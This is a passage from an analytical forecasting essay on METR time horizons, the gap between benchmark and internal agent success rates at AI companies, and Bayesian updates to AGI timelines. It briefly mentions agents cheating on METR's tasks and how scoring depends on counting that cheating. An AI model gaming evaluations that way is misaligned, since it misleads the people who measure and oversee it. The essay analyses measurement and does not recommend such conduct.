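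Critics have told Naam that the index might not be the ideal measure for this purpose. It combines mathematics with software, and a model can be better at one than the other. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166 points overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. A horizon inferred from the overall score will therefore be somewhat too long for coding. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the frontier was gaining about 15 points a year. If the horizon also doubles three times a year, the two extra points lengthen the estimate by a factor of only 1.3. The objection is correct, but the effect is too small to vindicate the benchmark.

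Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Naam responds in part by complaining that Anthropic has not released comparable figures. But a lead for Anthropic could not explain the multiples of 33 and 41, because these compare each company's internal results with its own model's benchmark score. The public models don't suggest a large lead, though Anthropic's unreleased models may have a larger one. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a software score of 167, three points above Astra's, and the two models tied on Epoch AI's office work.

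The most serious objection is that some tasks may be impossible. METR knows that most of its tasks can be completed because people have completed them, but nobody knows this about researchers' everyday requests. The idea may not work, the data may not exist, or the request may contradict itself. Suppose 15% of tasks of every length are impossible. Dividing OpenAI's success rates by 0.85 gives the agents' success rates on the possible tasks, and repeating the two-band calculation with those rates gives the following.

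| Horizon in October 2026 | All tasks possible | 15% of tasks impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 h | 3.5 h |
| 80% | 16 min | 34 min |
| Doubling time since March, 50% | 5.0 months | 4.1 months |
| Doubling time since March, 80% | 19 months | 7.3 months |

Assuming that 15% of the tasks are impossible doubles the 80% horizon and removes most of its apparent stagnation. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could exceed 80% success, so none would have an 80% horizon. The 15% figure is invented, but it isn't unreasonably high, given that maintainers accepted only 68% of human code that their projects had already merged. OpenAI could measure the true share by giving a sample of the delegated tasks to its own engineers.

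None of this removes the gap between the benchmark and internal horizons. Even if 15% of tasks are impossible, a 40-hour benchmark horizon is still 11 times as long as the internal one at 50% success. Naam is right that nobody should take METR's horizon as the length of task that a company can give an agent without checking its work. But the comparison at 80% success exaggerates the gap. The 50% horizon is safer to use because it is much closer to the length of the tasks that OpenAI scored.

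### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also claims that the gap widens every month. His evidence is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from either the index or *AI 2027*. Those four months cover one doubling on the unbroken trend, and the 80% horizon is the statistic most sensitive to impossible tasks and to the choice of slope.

A slightly longer comparison is possible at 50% success. The next table divides METR's benchmark horizons by the internal horizons calculated above. For March, it uses three alternative benchmark horizons. The first is Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the record at the time. The other two are for GPT-5.4, a model that OpenAI's own staff could use, which scored 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if it counts as success. The October column uses Astra's 40 hours throughout.

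| Benchmark model in March | Slopes for OpenAI's data | Gap in March | Gap in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | separate | 14 | 18 |
| Opus 4.6 | one slope | 20 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | separate | 7 to 15 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | one slope | 9 to 21 | 16 |

The gap may have more than doubled in seven months, or it may have shrunk. Growth seems more likely, since three of the four rows and METR's study of pull requests point that way. But the benchmark horizons alone are uncertain by a factor of two, which is enough to reverse most of these changes. METR's original paper also found similar progress on messy and clean tasks, which is evidence against a growing gap. Overall, the evidence supports somewhat better than even odds that the gap is growing, but not certainty.

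The two possibilities soon produce very different horizons. The next table projects both from the October horizons. In the upper row, internal horizons double every 4 months, like the benchmark. In the lower row, they keep to their pace since March, doubling every 5 months at 50% and every 19 months at 80%.

| Gap | 50%, end of 2027 | 50%, end of 2028 | 80%, end of 2027 | 80%, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
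| Constant | 27 h | 220 h | 3.4 h | 27 h |
| Growing | 17 h | 87 h | 28 min | 44 min |

At the end of 2028, an agent on the upper path would complete without help most work that takes a person a few days. An agent on the lower path would sometimes manage a task that takes a person two work weeks, but it would still fail one in five tasks that take a person 45 minutes, so someone would have to check nearly everything it did. That combination is odd, which is a reason to doubt that the 80% horizon will keep growing so slowly.

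Both paths imply success rates that OpenAI could report in October 2027, if it uses the same task-length bands and method. With a constant gap, agents would complete 77% of 2-to-4-hour tasks and 68% of 4-to-8-hour tasks without help. If the growth since March continues unchanged, they would complete 64% and 58%. The paths differ more on the shorter tasks, by 13 percentage points compared with 10. Differences of that size would be easy to see in thousands of sessions, but a change in which tasks staff delegate could also easily produce them.

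A fixed set of tasks would deal with that problem. OpenAI or Google could save a few hundred requests that researchers made in October 2026, along with the code and data as they were at the time, and run each new agent on them. Staff would have to judge the results by hand and keep the solutions out of later training data. METR could do something similar at lower cost by rating the tasks in TH2 on its 16 features and publishing separate horizons for the messier and cleaner halves. If the ratio between the two horizons were about the same a year later, the case for a growing gap would be much weaker, at least for the kinds of mess that a task collection can contain.

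## Working out how far each camp should move

A forecaster can turn a time horizon into a date with one line of arithmetic:

months to the milestone = T · log2(required horizon / current horizon)

T is the doubling time in months, and the logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour in February 2026, and Kokotajlo thinks an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one work year, or 2,000 hours. Getting there takes 11 doublings, so agents would reach that horizon in late 2029 if each doubling takes four months, or in mid-2032 if each takes seven.

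These dates apply to tasks like METR's. According to Naam, 80% horizons on real work are 33 times shorter inside OpenAI, and 41 times shorter inside Google, than their models' benchmark scores imply. If the gap stays at 30-fold, reaching the same horizon on real work takes another 4.9 doublings (log2(30)), or 20 months at the faster pace and 34 at the slower one. The next table repeats the calculation from November 2026, assuming that GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is 8 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

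| Starting point | Gap for messy work | Doublings to one work year | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h, February 2026 | none | 11.0 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| 1 h, February 2026 | 30-fold | 15.9 | mid-2031 | spring 2035 |
| 8 h, November 2026 | none | 8.0 | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| 8 h, November 2026 | 30-fold | 12.9 | early 2031 | spring 2034 |

The doubling time matters most. With 13 doublings to go, one extra month per doubling delays the date by 13 months, while doubling the required horizon delays it by only one doubling time. But the doubling time on real work is also the least certain number. If each month has its own slope, OpenAI's four success rates for March and October 2026 give an 80% horizon of 16 minutes that doubles every 19 months. The horizon would then reach one work year in about 20 years, almost exactly the median superforecaster's date for AGI.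 If both months share one slope, the same rates give a horizon of 28 minutes that doubles every 3.5 months and reaches one work year in spring 2030.

The formula also works backwards, giving the horizon that a target date requires. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is 16 months after METR's November update, or four doublings on the unbroken trend, which would bring the 80% horizon to 128 hours, a little over three work weeks. Kokotajlo's requirement for an Automated Coder is about 16 times longer. For OpenAI to meet its target, either 128 hours must be enough or progress must speed up.

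A different method compares progress with a scenario, which avoids the need for a required horizon. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and described a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At their revised 75%, the same calculation gives August 2027 to December 2028. This method relies on the scenario's causal assumptions, so it can't help someone who doubts that coding automation leads quickly to superintelligence.

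### How far one reading should move a forecaster

Bayes' rule says how much to change a belief when evidence arrives. In odds form, it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of something with probability p are p / (1 − p), so 25% is 1 to 3 and 75% is 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

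The probabilities here are illustrative, since neither camp seems to have published odds on the trend. Suppose generalists give a 25% chance that the trend holds through 2027 and insiders give 75%, and that the only alternative is a slowdown to a doubling time of seven months. The checkpoint is a 50% horizon of 300 hours at the end of 2027, which lies between the 400 hours implied by the current trend and the 150 hours implied by the slower one. Assume the probability of a reading above 300 hours is 0.8 if the trend holds and 0.1 if it slows. These values are close to the 0.72 and 0.08 that result if the only error is in measuring growth, with a standard deviation of 0.72 doublings.

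The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. A reading above 300 hours would take the generalists' odds from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, or 73%. But this assumes that the reading means something. The tasks might be too short for the model, or the result might depend on how METR counts cheating. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the reading is uninformative, in which case it has a 0.45 chance of landing above 300 hours whichever trend is true. The probabilities become

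- 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.695 if the trend holds;
- 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.205 if it slows.

The likelihood ratio for a reading above 300 hours falls from 8 to 3.4, which raises the generalists to only 53% and the insiders from 75% to 91%. A reading below 300 hours has a ratio of 0.305 / 0.795, or 0.38, which lowers the insiders to about 54% and the generalists to 11%.

| Chance that the reading is uninformative | Likelihood ratio above 300 h | Generalists after a reading above | Insiders after a reading below |
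|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 73% | 40% |
| 15% | 4.9 | 62% | 47% |
| 30% | 3.4 | 53% | 54% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 43% | 61% |

Given the trouble METR had measuring Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, 30% may be too favorable to the measurements. *How to game the METR plot* argues that people in AI safety have changed their timelines far too much because of METR's chart. Frontier progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, a range in which the original collection had just 14 tasks. Later collections have more tasks, but the frontier has moved to longer tasks, which are again scarce.

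The 30% applies to someone who will see only the headline number. A forecaster who can read METR's methods should check whether the result is informative and choose the likelihood ratio accordingly. If the tasks are long enough and the result holds under both ways of counting cheating, the ratio is closer to 8. Otherwise, it is close to 1 and nobody should move. Using 3.4 in both cases makes the forecaster move too little after a good measurement and too much after a bad one.

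It also helps to keep the two trends separate instead of forecasting somewhere between them. Many of the forecasts in Todd's scorecard were too slow. Todd explains that they were halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one, and progress stayed on the faster one. A forecaster with even odds on 400 and 150 hours might write down 250, which neither trend predicts. A forecaster who writes down both horizons and their odds can compare the result with each trend's prediction.

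### From the trend to an AGI date

Believing in the trend is not the same as believing that AGI is near. A forecaster's probability of AGI by a given date is

P(AGI) = P(trend) × P(AGI if the trend holds) + P(no trend) × P(AGI if it does not)

Suppose generalists give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 if the trend is unbroken through 2027, and a 5% chance otherwise. They give the trend a 25% chance of staying unbroken, so their overall probability of AGI by that date is 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5%, or 10%. A reading above 300 hours raises their probability for the trend from 25% to 53%, but their overall probability of AGI rises only to 0.53 × 25% + 0.47 × 5%, or 16%. If insiders use 80% and 30% instead of 25% and 5%, a reading below 300 hours lowers their overall probability from 68% to 57%.

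The change in a forecaster's probability of AGI equals the change in their belief in the trend multiplied by the difference between their probabilities of AGI if the trend holds and if it breaks. That difference is 20 percentage points for the generalists, so a 28-point rise in their belief in the trend raises their probability of AGI by less than 6 points. These conditional probabilities also limit how far each camp can move. A generalist who became certain of the trend would only reach 25%, and an insider who became certain that it had broken would still be at 30%.

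If the trend held until the end of 2032, the 80% horizon would grow from 8 hours to about 1,300 work years. Dividing by 30 to account for messy work leaves 44 work years. Someone who expected such agents and still gave AGI only a 25% chance would need a very good explanation of what those agents would still lack.

But a reading at the end of 2027 is not direct evidence about 2030. Suppose the trend holds through 2028 and then slows to one doubling every eight months because compute grows half as fast. The 80% horizon would reach about 650 hours at the end of 2028 and 41,000 hours at the end of 2032. With the 30-fold gap, the horizon on messy work at the end of 2032 would be about 1,400 hours, or eight work months, which is short of Kokotajlo's one work year. A generalist can therefore accept that the trend held through 2028 and still expect AGI after 2032. This forecast depends on both a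 slowdown and a lasting gap for messy work, and there is some evidence for each.

The definition of AGI lowers the figure further. The Forecasting Research Institute's version limits the cost to five times that of human labour. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, which would come to $5.75 million over a year of 250 working days. One researcher may be getting the work of many people for that money, so the cost per task could still be low, and prices for a fixed level of ability tend to fall. But the bill shows that a long time horizon alone doesn't satisfy the definition.

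Recent history gives both camps some support. According to Todd, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. A generalist who learned from this record would think the trend more likely to continue, but would keep roughly the same estimate of how likely it is to lead to AGI.

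### Which assumptions would force a larger move

The next table changes the inputs one at a time and then together. Each cell shows the probability of AGI by the end of 2032 before and after the reading that counts against that camp's view.

| Change to the inputs | Generalists, reading above 300 h | Insiders, reading below 300 h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% → 16% | 68% → 57% |
| Reading known to be informative | 10% → 20% | 68% → 50% |
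| Even odds on the trend beforehand | 15% → 20% | 55% → 44% |
| Trend matters more for AGI | 16% → 29% | 63% → 47% |
| All three | 28% → 45% | 45% → 23% |

In the fourth row, generalists give AGI a 50% chance if the trend holds, and insiders give it only a 10% chance if the trend slows. These changes move each camp further than a better measurement would, but they also change where each camp starts. A generalist who accepts the 50% figure should be at 16% before any reading arrives. They can't start at 10% and plan to move to 29% later unless they also lower their odds that the trend holds.

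Generalists don't reach 50% in any row. To pass 50%, they would need even odds on the trend beforehand, a clean reading and at least a 56% chance of AGI if the trend holds. Insiders move more with these inputs because they think the trend matters more. That result follows from the 80% and 30% inputs, however, and some insiders no longer give the trend so much weight.

Another kind of evidence can move the insiders more than any horizon. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Take an insider who uses the low end of that range and has 68% by the end of 2032. If 2028 begins without such a system, the insider should fall to

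(0.675 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 50%

That is a larger drop than a missed horizon would cause, and no evaluator has to measure anything. An observer undecided between the camps can use the same fact. If generalists gave such an early arrival a probability of about 1%, its failure to happen favours them by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8, depending on which probability in the range the insider gave. The larger figure is not far below the ratio for the horizon checkpoint.

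The insiders' forecast, though, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they call for one in the same post. If the companies do slow down, a missed date will no longer be evidence against the forecast. The insiders should say now what would count as a substantial slowdown, because otherwise they could later cite almost any delayed release as one.

### Whether either camp could decline to update

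Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster who counts success as confirmation must count failure as evidence against their view. The average of the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the old one. In the worked example, generalists give a reading above 300 hours a probability of 0.33. That reading would raise their probability of AGI by 5.6 points, and a reading of 300 hours or less would lower it by 2.7. Weighted by 0.33 and 0.67, the two changes cancel, apart from rounding. If a generalist wouldn't update after a high reading, they have no grounds to count a low one as support.

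Kokotajlo and colleagues applied this rule in April, when they gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept saying that automated research was close. They argued that if nobody at the companies thought coding could be automated by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. Because some people there did think so, their belief had to be evidence in favour, though far from conclusive.

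A generalist can reasonably leave their forecast unchanged if AGI is about equally likely whether or not the trend holds. That reasoning also commits them to ignoring a break in the trend, and it leaves open what evidence would change their forecast. Superforecasters gave a partial answer in the pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, where month-long open-ended projects raised their estimated probability of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18%. A generalist who dismisses benchmarks, and then also dismisses open-ended work once agents can do it, cannot justify an unchanged forecast in this way.

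Generalists can reasonably update only a little if they expected the trend to hold all along. Suppose they give the trend a 75% chance of holding, as the insiders do, but put AGI at 12% if it holds and 4% if it does not. They start at 10%, like the generalists in the worked example, and a reading above 300 hours moves them to 11%.

The insiders have a similar excuse for a miss. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, for example, predicted that growth in horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but still took the pace at the time to suggest a median of three years to AGI. Someone with that view would already have allowed for a slowdown in 2027. Insiders who rely mainly on uplift or on Anthropic's internal progress could also move only a little, provided they had lowered the weight they give horizons before the reading. Most of them did so in August and November 2026,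 which is early enough.

Unreleased models are a weaker excuse for a low reading. A stronger model inside a company can make the public reading uninformative, but that also lowers the likelihood ratio for high readings.

ryan_greenblatt's post of August 2025 is a good example of a forecaster taking a miss seriously. There had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 had 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short. ryan_greenblatt treated this as evidence against the very fast case while noting that progress was still somewhat above the historical rate. A miss against an ambitious checkpoint can remove the fastest futures from a forecast without showing a break in the trend.

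Outsiders have a separate reason to move less than insiders after the same news. Under Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model, the acceleration that METR's Anthropic assessment implied had less than a 4% chance. To illustrate why the assessment moved them so far, suppose they had given a 10% chance to a rival account of AI progress under which such an acceleration had a 40% chance. Using 4% for their own model, the likelihood ratio is 10, so the rival's probability rises to 53%.

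Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the redactions make the estimate uninformative, in which case such a result would have a 22% chance under either account. The likelihood ratio then falls from 10 to 3.4, and the probability of the rival account rises only to 27%. That smaller update is reasonable for an outsider, but someone who had seen the redacted material could fairly move further in either direction.

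More discussion may not bring the camps together. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, describes an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months in structured discussion but converged very little. It concludes that the experts differ mostly in their causal models and forecasts rather than their moral views. The dispute over whether long time horizons lead to AGI is of the same kind, and a new measurement can't settle it if both sides accept the result but disagree about what it implies.

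### How far to move at each year-end

Even if the benchmark trend holds, AI performance on real work could either keep pace or fall further behind, so the example has to treat these cases separately. Suppose generalists consider the two cases equally likely, and put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at 40% if real work keeps pace and 10% if it falls behind. Insiders see a 75% chance that real work keeps pace, and put AGI at 90% if it does and 50% if it doesn't. The totals if the trend holds are then the same as before, 25% for generalists and 80% for insiders. If the trend slows, the probabilities remain 5% and 30%.

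The matching evidence is the share of 4-to-8-hour tasks that agents at OpenAI complete without help, which was 35% in October 2026. The next table shows projections of that share based on the October success rates.

| What happens | October 2027 | October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trend holds, constant gap | 68% | 89% |
| Benchmark trend holds, growing gap | 58% | 67% |
| Seven-month trend, constant gap | 54% | 72% |

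A line at 63% in 2027 and 80% in 2028 separates the top row, where real work keeps pace, from the other two. Staff may change what they delegate, so the example uses only a 60% chance of a 2027 result above the line for the top row, and 20% for the others. For 2028 the chances are 75% and 15%, because the paths are further apart. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, agents in the top row would only just reach 80% in 2028, so by then OpenAI would need to count only tasks that a person has finished.

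For the benchmark, the 2027 line is again 300 hours, with a 30% chance that the reading is uninformative. The 2028 line is 1,300 hours, roughly halfway between the two trends on a logarithmic scale. An informative reading would have a 95% chance of landing above it if the trend holds and a 5% chance if not. But METR will find it harder to build and time tasks of that length, so the chance of an uninformative reading, which has even odds of landing above the line, rises to 40%. The likelihood ratio is then 3.3, slightly lower than in 2027, because the added difficulty of measurement outweighs the benefit of another year for the trends to separate.

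The 80% lines are one fifth of the 50% lines. Both come from the same runs, so they count as one piece of evidence. The last two columns give each camp's probability of AGI by the end of 2032, compared with 10% and 68% now. Each row starts from those current probabilities and uses only that year's evidence.

| Year-end | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | OpenAI's 4-to-8-hour tasks | Generalists | Insiders |
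|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | anything near 50 h | anything near 10 h | 35%, already known | 10% (no change) | 68% (no change) |
| 2027 | above 300 h | above 60 h | above 63% | 24% (+14) | 84% (+16) |
| 2027 | above 300 h | above 60 h | below 63% | 12% (+2) | 68% (no change) |
| 2027 | below 300 h | below 60 h | above 63% | 11% (+1) | 72% (+4) |
| 2027 | below 300 h | below 60 h | below 63% | 6% (−4) | 48% (−20) |
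| 2028 | above 1,300 h | above 260 h | above 80% | 28% (+18) | 86% (+18) |
| 2028 | above 1,300 h | above 260 h | below 80% | 10% (no change) | 62% (−6) |
| 2028 | below 1,300 h | below 260 h | above 80% | 12% (+2) | 75% (+7) |
| 2028 | below 1,300 h | below 260 h | below 80% | 6% (−4) | 41% (−27) |

If the benchmark trend holds through 2027 but real work lags, both camps should barely change their forecasts, even though the chart would look like a clear success for the insiders. If METR's trend continues in 2028 and real work still lags, the insiders should lower their probability.

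The opposite mixed result, a missed benchmark with good progress on real work, slightly favours early AGI. This depends on trusting OpenAI's figures, which come from its own classifier. Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work are a useful check on those figures. If OpenAI's success rate passed the threshold while models still failed Hong's tests, it would be sensible to treat the evidence on real work as mixed and move about half as far.

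Success on both measures in 2027 would leave the camps slightly further apart, at 60 points instead of today's 58, because insiders would give AGI a 90% chance in the world that the evidence points to and generalists only 40%. Failure on both would narrow the gap to 42 points, almost entirely because insiders would lower their forecast. Success would narrow the gap only if generalists raised that 40%, and only work that they regard as close to AGI is likely to persuade them.

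A 2026 reading can't shift forecasts much in either direction, because the two trends imply similar time horizons of 50 and 46 hours. Even a reading of 100 hours would add only about one point to the generalists' total.

If the 50% horizon is above its line and the 80% horizon is below its own after METR has corrected for errors in the human times, the result belongs with the rows in which the benchmark holds and real work lags. In both cases, agents can complete long tasks, but too unreliably to work unattended. The 2028 rows don't account for whether AGI has arrived by then. If it hasn't, an insider who expected it before 2028 should update on that too, without repeating any part of the update already made for the missed horizon.
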